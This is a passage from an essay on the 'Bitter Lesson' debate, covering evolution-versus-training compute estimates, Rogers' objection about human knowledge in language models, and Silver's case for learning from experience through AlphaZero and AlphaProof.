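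*The Bitter Lesson's Btter Lessons (opinion piece)*, a set of notes on an essay from October 2025, tries to put a number on this. It estimates that evolution took about $10^{50}$ operations to produce human intelligence, while training a language model takes about $10^{26}$. On this view, human text stores computation already done, and a program that ignores it has to repeat the work. The estimate is very loose, because it counts $10^{30}$ organisms, nearly all of them microbes, living in parallel for 4.9 billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. But even if it is a trillion times too high, evolution still took about a trillion times as many operations as training does. Sutton would answer that a learning program need not repeat evolution, and AlphaGo Zero did not have to repeat the history of Go.

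Rogers, a computational linguist, makes a different objection, which would hold no matter how much computation was available. She argues that no method can do without human knowledge, because that knowledge is a large part of what a language model is supposed to learn. Developers can teach a model what a summary looks like by having it generate millions of practice summaries, but the facts in them still have to come from people. Because a Go program can generate both the positions and the correct results by itself, she thinks Sutton's analogy with games is a poor guide for research on language.

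Silver draws the opposite conclusion from the same programs. In *Is Human Data Enough?* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, he used AlphaGo and AlphaZero to argue that AI should move from an "era of human data" to an "era of experience". That September, he told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a system existing human knowledge does not answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. This resembles the closing argument of Sutton's essay, and it concerns what researchers should try to understand as much as what will work best.

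Silver's main example beyond games is AlphaProof, which treats mathematics as a game and gets its reward when a computer accepts its proof. In 2024, together with a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. The proof checker gives AlphaProof nearly everything that the rules of Go gave AlphaZero, so AlphaProof shows that the method extends to another problem with an exact test of success. But unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof did not start from random play. Hassabis says it combines language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search, and language models learn from human text. The closest successor to AlphaZero outside games therefore learned from human data before it learned from experience, as DeepMind's AlphaGo had in 2016.
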